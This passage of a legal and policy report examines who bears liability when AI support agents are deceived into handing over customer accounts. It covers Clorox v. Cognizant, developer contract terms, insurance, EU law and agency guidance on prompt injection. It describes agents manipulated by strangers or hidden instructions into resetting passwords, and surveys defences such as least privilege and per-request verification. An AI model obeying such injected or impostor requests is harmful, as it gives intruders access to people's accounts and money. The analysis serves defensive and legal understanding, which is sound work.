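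On 15 July, Orrick indicated that the claims would probably go forward (Yuan, *Claims against Meta over account hacking likely to go forward*, 2026). This is weak evidence of how he will rule, because he also leaned towards the users at a hearing in October 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Unlikely to Escape Hacked Facebook Account Class Action*, 2025) and dismissed all the claims three months later. No further ruling had been reported by early December 2026, so none of the claims has yet clearly survived.

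If Isgur wins on the deletion argument, the ruling would help people whom Meta leaves locked out. It would do less for someone complaining that an AI agent let the stranger in, because she needs a definite promise about security. The National Consumer Law Center's *Brief of Amici Curiae in Calise v. Meta* (2026), filed in an appeal over scam advertisements, argues that the promises in Facebook's terms are binding. Even if the court agrees, the limit on damages remains.

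California law does not enforce every such limit. Under section 1668 of its Civil Code, a contract cannot excuse a company from responsibility for its own fraud or wilful injury. The state's supreme court has applied this rule to a limit on damages as well as to a complete exclusion, in a case Nair covers in *California Supreme Court Strikes Willful Injury Limitation in BBQ Sauce Manufacturing Dispute*. An honest coding mistake is not wilful, so the claimant may have to argue gross negligence instead.

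### Clorox v. Cognizant

Gross negligence is central to a dispute between Clorox, which makes cleaning products, and Cognizant, the IT company it hired under a 2013 contract to run its human-staffed help desk. Hackers broke into Clorox's network in August 2023. According to Clorox, one of them simply phoned the desk and asked for passwords.

Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) describes three partial transcripts in Clorox's lawsuit against Cognizant, which allegedly show staff resetting passwords without asking for identifying details such as an employee number or a manager's name. In one call, the hacker says he has no password and the staff member offers to give him one. Clorox also accuses Cognizant of disregarding its password policies and wants punitive damages, according to CRN's *Clorox Sues Cognizant For Allegedly Providing Network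 Credentials Without Authentication*.

Clorox had to shut down systems, pause manufacturing and process orders by hand for weeks. It claims $380 million. Only $49 million of that is for repairing the damage, and most of the rest is for lost business, according to SecurityWeek's *Clorox Sues Cognizant for $380 Million Over 2023 Hack*.

Cognizant replies that Clorox hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services, which it performed reasonably, and not to defend the network. TechRadar's *Clorox sues Cognizant for "giving away" passwords which led to major breach* quotes Cognizant calling Clorox's internal security "inept". If Clorox's security was poor, that would not explain the phone calls, but it could reduce what Cognizant owes. A few reset passwords should not be enough to stop a company's factories, and a jury might find that better defences inside Clorox would have contained the attack.

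In March 2026, a California state judge dismissed Clorox's claim of intentional misrepresentation against Cognizant but let most of the case continue (Atkins, 2026, *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*). *Can You Bypass a Liability Cap?*, by the law firm Hunton, explains that the contract capped damages and waived consequential losses, with exceptions for gross negligence and obligations about data. The court declined to strike out the $380 million claim and treated password handling as a critical security function. A lapse in routine administration might have supported only an ordinary, capped claim for breach of contract.

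The ruling concerns Clorox's allegations, which Clorox still has to prove. In California, gross negligence means a lack of even slight care, or an extreme departure from what a reasonable person would do. If Clorox proves ordinary negligence but not gross negligence or a breach of the data obligations, the cap and the waiver could remove most of its claim.

### If the help desk were an AI agent

If Cognizant had given the same job to an AI agent, Clorox's basic contract claim would be nearly the same, because a supplier that promised to verify callers breaks that promise whether a person or a program skips the check. Such a case may soon arise, since Cognizant's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to investors, says that the company increasingly uses AI in the services it sells.

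Gross negligence would be harder to prove with an AI agent. A jury can listen to a recording of someone giving away a password and decide how careless that person was. Software cannot be careless, so Clorox would have to show that people at Cognizant were, perhaps because they never tested the agent against impostors or left it running after complaints. If they had tested it properly and it still failed, Cognizant's liability cap would probably still apply. The exception for data obligations would then matter more, if its wording covers a breach that involved no fault.

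A badly configured agent may also harm more people than an employee would, because it can repeat a mistake with everyone who asks until somebody notices. An employee who makes a mistake on one call may get the next one right. Contracts often cap liability at a single total, so the cap covers a smaller share of the loss as the number of victims grows.

In a California court, AB 316 would bar Cognizant from arguing that the agent caused the harm autonomously. Cognizant could still argue that the model was faulty and try to recover its losses from the company that made it.

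### What model developers accept

Model developers' standard terms leave most of this risk with their customers. OpenAI's business terms of November 2023 and Anthropic's commercial terms of June 2025 both capped the developer's liability, with some exceptions, at about what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. Both also included an indemnity (a promise to cover legal claims against the customer), but mainly for intellectual property infringement claims, so it would not have helped a retailer whose agent had given an impostor access to an account. Developers revise these terms often, and large customers may negotiate better ones.

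Anthropic's terms made the customer responsible for deciding whether the model's output suited its purpose and whether a person should review it first. Although that wording fits text better than actions, it probably covers a password reset, because an agent acts by producing output that other software carries out. OpenAI's terms required customers to indemnify OpenAI against claims arising from the applications they built. If an account holder sued OpenAI over a retailer's support agent, OpenAI could therefore try to make the retailer pay.

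These terms are defensible. The developer may earn only a few cents from a conversation, and the deployer decides whether the agent can release a bank balance or only report opening hours. The deployer can also put a conventional check behind the agent. But only the developer can retrain its model, and a liability cap of one year's fees gives it little financial reason to spend much on doing so.

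IT contractors sometimes accept more liability. In *Copart, Inc. v. Sparta Consulting* (Midpage), the contract capped the contractor's liability at the greater of $5 million and the amounts paid or payable under it, except in cases of gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

### Contribution and the effect of a cap

When several businesses cause the same loss, a court can often make any one of them pay the account holder in full, so she does not have to find and sue them all. Many US states have restricted this rule. The business that pays can then claim contribution, meaning that the others reimburse it according to their share of the fault.

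The deployer can usually claim contribution only from a business that was itself liable to the account holder. If the model developer owed her no duty of care, or the economic loss rule protects it, the deployer has no contribution claim against the developer and must rely on the contract between them.

A liability cap in the deployer's contract with the model developer can reduce the deployer's claim for contribution, even if the developer was also liable to the account holder. Suppliers often word a cap to cover every claim "arising out of or relating to" the agreement, which would normally include a claim for contribution. English law expressly preserves contract terms that regulate or exclude contribution. The cap does not reduce what the account holder can claim, because she never agreed to it. If the cap is a year's fees, the deployer may therefore pay her in full and recover only that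 amount from the developer.

*HR Software Loophole* (2026) examines a similar problem with software that employers use to manage staff. It finds that tort claims rarely overcome the economic loss rule. It proposes letting employers claim contribution from software vendors in discrimination and wage cases, and refusing to enforce some liability caps on grounds of gross negligence or public policy. The proposal on caps would suit small deployers, who usually accept a developer's terms with a click. It is less convincing for a large company that negotiated the cap and may have paid a lower price in return.

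### Product liability in the United States

An account holder might avoid some of these difficulties by suing the developer for a defective product. Product liability does not depend on a contract between them, and for some defects she does not have to prove that the developer was careless. American courts disagree on whether software is a product. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that an algorithm used in bail decisions was not a product under New Jersey law. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother whose son had died by suicide to bring product liability claims over defects in a chatbot app, but not over the ideas the app expressed.

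An agent that resets passwords looks more like the app in *Garcia*, since the complaint would be about what the agent did. The claimant would then have to show what was wrong with it. In most states she has a design defect claim only if a safer design was reasonably available, which involves much the same weighing of costs as negligence. A manufacturing defect, where the product departs from its intended design, makes the maker liable no matter how careful it was.

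Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that existing tort law needs only modest changes for AI, and that courts should treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. On that view, a developer that meant its model to resist hidden instructions but trained it on too few examples might be strictly liable. But a manufacturing defect is usually a fault in one item, such as a cracked bottle, while every copy of the model would share this weakness, which makes it look more like a design choice.

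The classification may not matter much to someone who has lost only money, because American product liability generally excludes purely financial losses, as negligence law often does. A component maker can also argue that its part was sound and that the deployer connected it to the wrong systems.

### The new European directive

European Union Directive 2024/2853 treats software as a product, including AI systems and programs that people use over the internet. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so it does not cover the Instagram takeovers. A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but does not have to prove carelessness. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and in some circumstances can presume the defect or the link. A company cannot contract out of this liability, so a $100 cap would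 be no defence.

Under the Directive, software is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider relevant safety requirements, including those on cybersecurity. A manufacturer can also be liable if it fails to supply a security update needed to keep the product safe. A third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability, and the recitals give the example of someone who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. But the account holder's own carelessness can reduce her compensation.

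A model developer could be liable as the maker of a defective component, alongside the company that built the agent. But only individuals can claim compensation under the Directive, and only for certain kinds of damage.

| Result of an account takeover | Position under the Directive |
|---|---|
| The owner develops a medically recognised psychological illness | Covered |
| The intruder destroys personal photographs | Covered, unless she can restore them free of charge |
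| The intruder destroys files she uses for work | Outside |
| The intruder reads or copies private messages | Outside, because a data leak is not destruction or corruption of data |
| She is locked out but her data are intact | Probably outside |
| The intruder moves money from her account | Probably outside, as a purely financial loss |
| A company loses sales | Outside |

The Directive therefore gives no remedy for the most common results of a takeover. An account holder who has lost money or privacy will usually do better under the GDPR or payment law.

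### Insurance

Businesses usually insure against these losses under several policies. A cyber policy typically pays for investigating a breach, notifying customers and defending claims. A crime policy covers money stolen from the business itself. General liability insurance mainly covers injury and damage to physical property, and often excludes data breaches.

Crime insurers and policyholders have long disputed whether losses from deception count as computer fraud. In *Medidata v. Federal Insurance* (2018), employees sent about $4.8 million to a thief after receiving emails that seemed to come from their company's president. A federal appeals court held that the policy's computer fraud coverage applied.

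*Interactive Communications v. Great American* (2018) reached the opposite result, and its facts are closer to the deception of an AI agent. Callers exploited a coding error in an automated phone system to load the same credit onto prepaid cards several times, which cost the company $11.4 million. The court accepted that the callers had used a computer. But the policy covered only losses resulting "directly" from that use, and the money was lost later, when people spent the credit. An insurer could make the same argument about a password reset that leads to a theft days later, though the argument would be weaker if the agent had sent the money itself.

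Many insurers now sell separate cover for social engineering, usually with a much lower limit. Some of these policies apply only if an employee acts in good faith on a fraudulent instruction. An AI agent is not an employee, so a company that replaces its staff with software could lose this cover without noticing. Courts usually read ambiguous policies in the policyholder's favour, but this may not help the company because "employee" is not very ambiguous.

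Insurers have also begun to exclude AI by name. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. These exclusions should matter little in most account takeovers, which such policies seldom cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader AI exclusion for other policies, including errors and omissions insurance, which covers claims over faulty professional services. That exclusion could leave a contractor uninsured for the service it sells. Other insurers expressly cover AI. Coalition, for example, has offered cyber insurance since 2024 that includes security failures caused by AI.

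A company with suitable insurance may still bear a large part of the loss. Cognizant told investors that it keeps a significant part of its risk through deductibles, and that an insurer might refuse a future claim. An insurer that does pay can usually pursue the policyholder's suppliers, but it gets only the rights the policyholder had, so the same caps apply.

### One loss through the chain

Suppose a retailer's AI agent lets strangers into 2,000 customer accounts. A contractor built the agent on a model licensed from a developer. The retailer owes the customers $1.8 million, spends $700,000 on investigation and repairs, and loses $500,000 in sales, for a total of $3 million. For simplicity, suppose a court would assign 50% of the fault for the whole loss to the retailer, 30% to the contractor and 20% to the developer. Without caps on liability, the contractor would pay $900,000 and the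 developer $600,000.

The contracts cap liability at a year's fees, which is $400,000 for the contractor and $60,000 for the developer. The retailer's cyber policy has a $250,000 deductible. The policy might pay the rest of the retailer's loss, or the insurer might successfully apply a $500,000 limit for social engineering. The last column assumes that the contractor was grossly negligent and that its contract makes an exception to the cap for gross negligence.

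| Who pays | Both caps apply, full insurance | Both caps apply, limited insurance | Contractor's cap fails, limited insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | $400,000 | $400,000 | $900,000 |
| Model developer | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Insurer | $2,290,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Retailer | $250,000 | $2,040,000 | $1,540,000 |

The wording of the insurance policy makes a difference of $1.79 million to the retailer, much more than the $500,000 it gains by defeating the contractor's liability cap. In every case, the developer pays a tenth of the loss corresponding to its share of the fault.

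These figures assume that the customers can recover their full losses, which average $900 each. If the retailer's terms validly capped each customer's recovery at $100, the retailer would owe only $200,000, and the customers would bear the other $1.6 million.

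## Official guidance and new legislation on AI agents

Since December 2025, government bodies in several countries have advised companies on how to deploy AI agents. Most of this advice is not binding, so an account holder cannot sue a company just for ignoring it. It can still affect who wins a lawsuit, because courts, regulators and contract drafters often adopt standards written by others.

### How guidance acquires legal force

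In a negligence claim, official advice is evidence of what a careful company would have known and done. It carries less weight than a safety statute, whose breach can by itself establish carelessness in many American states. A company that didn't follow the advice may show that it had a good reason. The claimant must also show that the missing precaution would have prevented her loss. This requirement matters because almost every company will have missed something on a long list of recommendations.

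Advice can only show what a company should have known after the advice was published. On 8 December 2025, more than four months before the Instagram breach, David C warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a blog post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), that prompt injection may never be fully preventable. Six agencies published joint guidance on 1 May, according to CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency. The breach was two weeks old by then, so this guidance would mainly help owners who lost their accounts in May.

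Guidance becomes binding if a contract requires it. A deployer can make its contractor promise to follow a named document, and a contractor that doesn't has broken the contract even if its own approach was reasonable, though any cap on liability still applies. A specific promise, such as one that the agent will compare two addresses, is easier to enforce than a general promise to meet "industry guidance" because the parties have less room to argue about whether it was kept.

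Regulators judge companies by whether they protect against well-known weaknesses. Khanna cites the FTC's 2003 settlement with the clothing company Guess, which had failed to protect its customers against SQL injection, and argues that developers who neglect indirect prompt injection may similarly owe their users a duty of care.

David C's post exposes a weakness in that comparison. SQL injection has a reliable fix, because a programmer can make a database treat whatever a visitor types as data and never as a command. A language model doesn't separate the two, since it only predicts the next piece of text. A regulator can fault a company that, like Guess, left out an available fix. It can't fault a company for lacking a fix that doesn't exist, but it can fault one for giving great power to software that strangers can deceive.

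Some American states give legal protection to companies that follow a recognized security standard. Under Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018, a company has a defence to certain tort claims over a data breach if its security programme reasonably conforms to a listed framework, such as those of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Connecticut and Texas protect a qualifying company only from punitive damages, and the Texas law covers only businesses with fewer than 250 employees.

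These laws may do little to protect the deployer of a deceived agent. They refer to general security frameworks, so a company could try to qualify without having considered AI agents. The claimant would answer that a programme that ignores a new way into customers' accounts does not reasonably conform to those frameworks. Ohio's defence also covers only breaches in which someone acquires personal data and creates a risk of fraud, so it would not protect a deployer whose agent sent a customer's money to a stranger without releasing any data.

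### What the agencies expect

The Australian Signals Directorate wrote the joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), with counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. Singapore launched its own framework on 22 January 2026, according to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), an announcement by its digital ministry, MDDI. Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, published the current version, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), on 20 May.

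NIST was at an earlier stage in early 2026. The law firm Pillsbury reported that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was inviting banks, hospitals and schools to describe their difficulties with AI agents, in sessions that would inform possible guidance. Another part of NIST had released a concept paper on how agents should identify themselves and prove what they are authorized to do. A concept paper proposes work and sets no requirements, so a deployer can hardly breach it.

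The published documents agree most closely on permissions. An agent should have only the powers its task requires, and ordinary software should enforce those limits. IMDA prefers controls that block an agent from using a tool over instructions not to use it. A deployer whose only safeguard was a written instruction to the agent would therefore struggle to show it had followed official advice.

David C endorses a rule from an online discussion between Willison and another developer, Baibhav Bista. The rule is that when a model processes information from someone, its permissions should drop to that person's level. A stranger who has not logged in has no permissions over an account, so an agent reading the stranger's message should have none either. The rule would have blocked the Instagram resets, but it would also stop an agent from helping a genuine owner who is locked out, unless separate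 software had first verified the owner's identity.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want each agent to be a "distinct principal" with its own digital keys. In computer security, a principal is anyone or anything that a system can identify, so the phrase does not make the software a principal in agency law. IMDA adds that an agent should not have wider permissions than the person who authorizes it, and that records should show whether it was acting for someone or independently. Such records would help in court, because if an employee's email agent uses her login, the employer's records may otherwise show only that she opened a file, even if the agent opened it.

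Both documents call for human approval of the most consequential acts. Under the joint guidance, the company, not the agent, decides which acts need approval. IMDA's examples include editing sensitive data, making payments and anything irreversible. IMDA also warns that people who review many requests tend to approve them automatically, and it suggests tracking how often reviewers refuse and how long they take. Those figures could hurt a deployer in litigation, since a record of 10,000 resets approved in a row, at two seconds each, would be poor evidence of care.

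The agencies also expect detailed logs. David C recommends recording enough to spot an attack in progress, which may mean logging everything the model reads and writes. Failed attempts are also worth logging, because an attacker usually needs several tries. The joint guidance recommends preventing agents from altering their own logs, but acknowledges that the records can be huge, repetitive and hard to interpret. The expense may be worthwhile for a European deployer, which must prove that its security was appropriate.

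### Whether an agent may change who controls an account

None of these documents directly addresses whether an agent that outsiders can talk to may decide by itself to give someone else an account. Their general advice suggests the following answers.

| Document | Status | May the agent decide alone? | Who pays if it goes wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| David C, December 2025 | Blog post for security professionals | No, if the person asking could not make the change himself | Not addressed |
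| Australian Signals Directorate and partners, May 2026 | Non-binding guidance | No; each request needs verification, and high-impact acts need human approval | Organizations should define legal accountability in their policies |
| IMDA, version 1.5, May 2026 | Voluntary framework | It depends on the risk | Deployers "remain accountable", but no rule on compensation |
| NIST, early 2026 | Consultation and concept paper | No answer yet | Not addressed |

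The joint guidance contains the example closest to an account takeover. In it, an agent handles support tickets and can look up customers' accounts. An attacker compromises a scheduling tool connected to the agent, and the agent keeps relying on permissions it checked earlier. The agencies conclude that sensitive account functions "should require per-request verification". The same safeguard applies when an attacker persuades the agent instead of compromising a tool.

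The same agencies recommend agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", so a claimant could go further and argue that no company should use an agent for account recovery. Read that literally, the recommendation would rule out most useful support agents. The deployer can point out that the agencies also explain how to control privileged and high-impact actions, which would be unnecessary if companies were never to let agents take them. The more natural reading is that a company may let an agent receive a reset request and collect the details, but not decide whether the person asking owns the account.

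An IMDA case study is harder to reconcile with this. Dayos, an automation company, replaced its internal ticketing system with an agent. The company classified each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether human review was realistic. The lowest tier, which includes password resets, makes up about 60% of tickets. The agent handles these without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. Permission changes are in the highest tier, which the agent is not allowed to handle.

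Dayos treats a password reset as fully reversible. A company can change the password again, but an intruder will still know what he has read. If Clorox's allegations against Cognizant are right, wrongly resetting passwords can be very costly even when the help desk serves only a company's own staff. In Dayos's system the user confirms the agent's proposed solution, which is no safeguard if the user is an impostor. The case study does not describe how the agent identifies the user, and a deployer without a sound method for doing so should not treat the case study as official approval for automated resets.

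Another of IMDA's case studies is a better guide for agents that deal with the public. Stability Solutions, which builds blockchain systems, gave its internal agents wide access to information, but the agent that answers outsiders' questions has its own limited dataset, and employees screen messages before they reach it. Any company can limit the data its agent can access, though few could have employees screen millions of support requests.

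The documents offer little guidance on liability. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organizations remain legally accountable for their agents even though the framework is voluntary. That accountability must come from Singapore's ordinary law, because a voluntary framework cannot give an account holder a claim. The joint guidance recommends that companies define legal accountability in an internal policy, but such a policy determines only which of a company's own managers must answer for the agent. The CMA's comparison of an agent with an employee is clearer, but it does not give an account holder a claim either.

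### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024, which is binding, requires a high-risk AI system to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities (Article 15(5)). Where appropriate, its protections must address inputs designed to make the model err, a description that fits prompt injection well. The protections must suit the circumstances and the risk, so a single successful deception would not prove a violation.

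It is less clear whether a plain request exploits a vulnerability if nobody told the agent to check. The better view is that it does, because a missing check is a weakness in the system even if someone can exploit it just by asking. The hacking statutes raise a similar question, and a court might read them narrowly to protect a defendant from prison. That reason does not apply to Article 15(5), which concerns the quality of the product.

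Article 15(5) sets a requirement for the system, and the main duty to meet it falls on the provider, the business that develops the system or has it developed and supplies or uses it under its own name. A retailer that commissions a support agent under its own brand could be both provider and deployer. Article 26 adds duties for deployers of high-risk systems. They must:

- follow the provider's instructions;
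- give competent people the authority to oversee the system;
- monitor it, suspend its use if it presents a serious risk and report serious incidents;
- keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

An ordinary customer-support agent is probably not high-risk, so neither article would apply to it. The Act covers certain uses listed in its Annex III, which the National Law Review says include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Resetting passwords is not among them. Checking a customer's face to confirm her identity does not make an agent high-risk either, because the Act exempts that kind of verification. But a bank's agent that also assessed whether customers could afford a loan would probably be high-risk.

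The Act also covers AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, clarifies that software meant only for user assistance, convenience or efficient service has no safety function. Being an agent does not by itself make software high-risk. The amendment mentions "Agentic AI" only in a new annex's list of technologies for organizations that certify high-risk systems.

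This classification depends on what a system is for rather than what it can do. A program that ranks job applicants may be high-risk even if it only produces a score, while an agent that can hand over any account on a social network is not. Khanna would give more weight to what a system can do, and wants closer oversight of agents that can change data or carry out commands, particularly in high-risk industries. That would cover the support agents discussed here, but also many harmless ones, such as an agent that reschedules dental appointments, unless the law distinguished between kinds of change.

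The July amendment also postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late. The start date for Annex III systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the rules apply from 2 August 2028. A system in use by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, although public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030. Companies often replace the model behind an agent, and regulators may have to decide whether that counts as a significant change.

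A support agent is still subject to some lighter rules. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers and deployers must also support their staff in learning about AI. Neither rule would stop an impostor from gaining access. For now, the GDPR's security duty matters much more to account holders. A claimant who cited Article 15(5) as a general standard of care would face the objection that legislators chose to limit it to high-risk systems.

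### Proposals on civil liability

Recent legislation, such as California's AB 316 and the EU's new product liability directive, has mostly removed defences or revised product liability rules without giving account holders a clear new claim.

The AI LEAD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would go further. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it in September 2025 to let people sue the developers of AI systems under federal product liability rules, for financial as well as physical harm. Account holders might then not have to argue that software is a product. But the bill is aimed mainly at developers, and in an account takeover the fault often lies in how the deployer connected the model to its customers' accounts. Developers facing such claims might also forbid deployers to use their models for account recovery, even deployers whose checks are sound.

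Khanna proposes a more direct remedy: a statute requiring deployers to take reasonable precautions against indirect prompt injection. This duty would settle the disagreement among American courts over whether a company has a duty to protect data from criminals, and would give companies a financial reason to improve their precautions. However, as with strict liability, the legislature would also have to make purely financial losses recoverable. The legislature should define the duty by the agent's powers rather than by how well the agent resists deception.

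### Proposals to amend the CFAA

Khanna would also widen the CFAA's definition of "exceeds authorized access" to cover a system that someone compels to act outside its user's approved objectives. This is meant to cover indirect injection. Prosecutors would no longer need to rely on 18 U.S.C. § 2(b), and victims could use the wider definition when they sue.

The amendment would miss the Instagram takeovers unless "user" meant the deployer, because a stranger who writes to a company's support agent is the agent's user, and the agent does what he wants. The amendment might also treat advertising as hacking, since a shop whose web page persuades a shopping agent to buy a more expensive printer has arguably led the agent away from its user's objectives. A test based on objectives would also bring back the inquiry into purpose that the Supreme Court rejected in *Van Buren*.

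Congress could instead punish anyone who intentionally causes a computer to give access that they know they are not entitled to. California's statute already covers causing access, and the UK's Computer Misuse Act is similarly broad. Such a law would cover hidden instructions as well as direct requests, and would let victims sue on the same basis. Its main disadvantage is that it would put researchers who test agents without permission at legal risk, which critics also say of the British law. An exception for good-faith testing would reduce that risk, though Congress would have to decide whether it covered tests on strangers' accounts.

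Other reformers want a narrower statute. Aaron's Law, a 2013 bill named after the programmer Aaron Swartz, would have limited the access offences to people who knowingly circumvent a technological or physical barrier. Congress did not pass it. Such a rule would make it clearer what is forbidden and protect people who merely break a website's terms. But it would also make a takeover harder to prosecute when the agent had not been instructed to check anything, because the prosecutor would have to show that the stranger circumvented the account's password by using a reset link the company had sent him.
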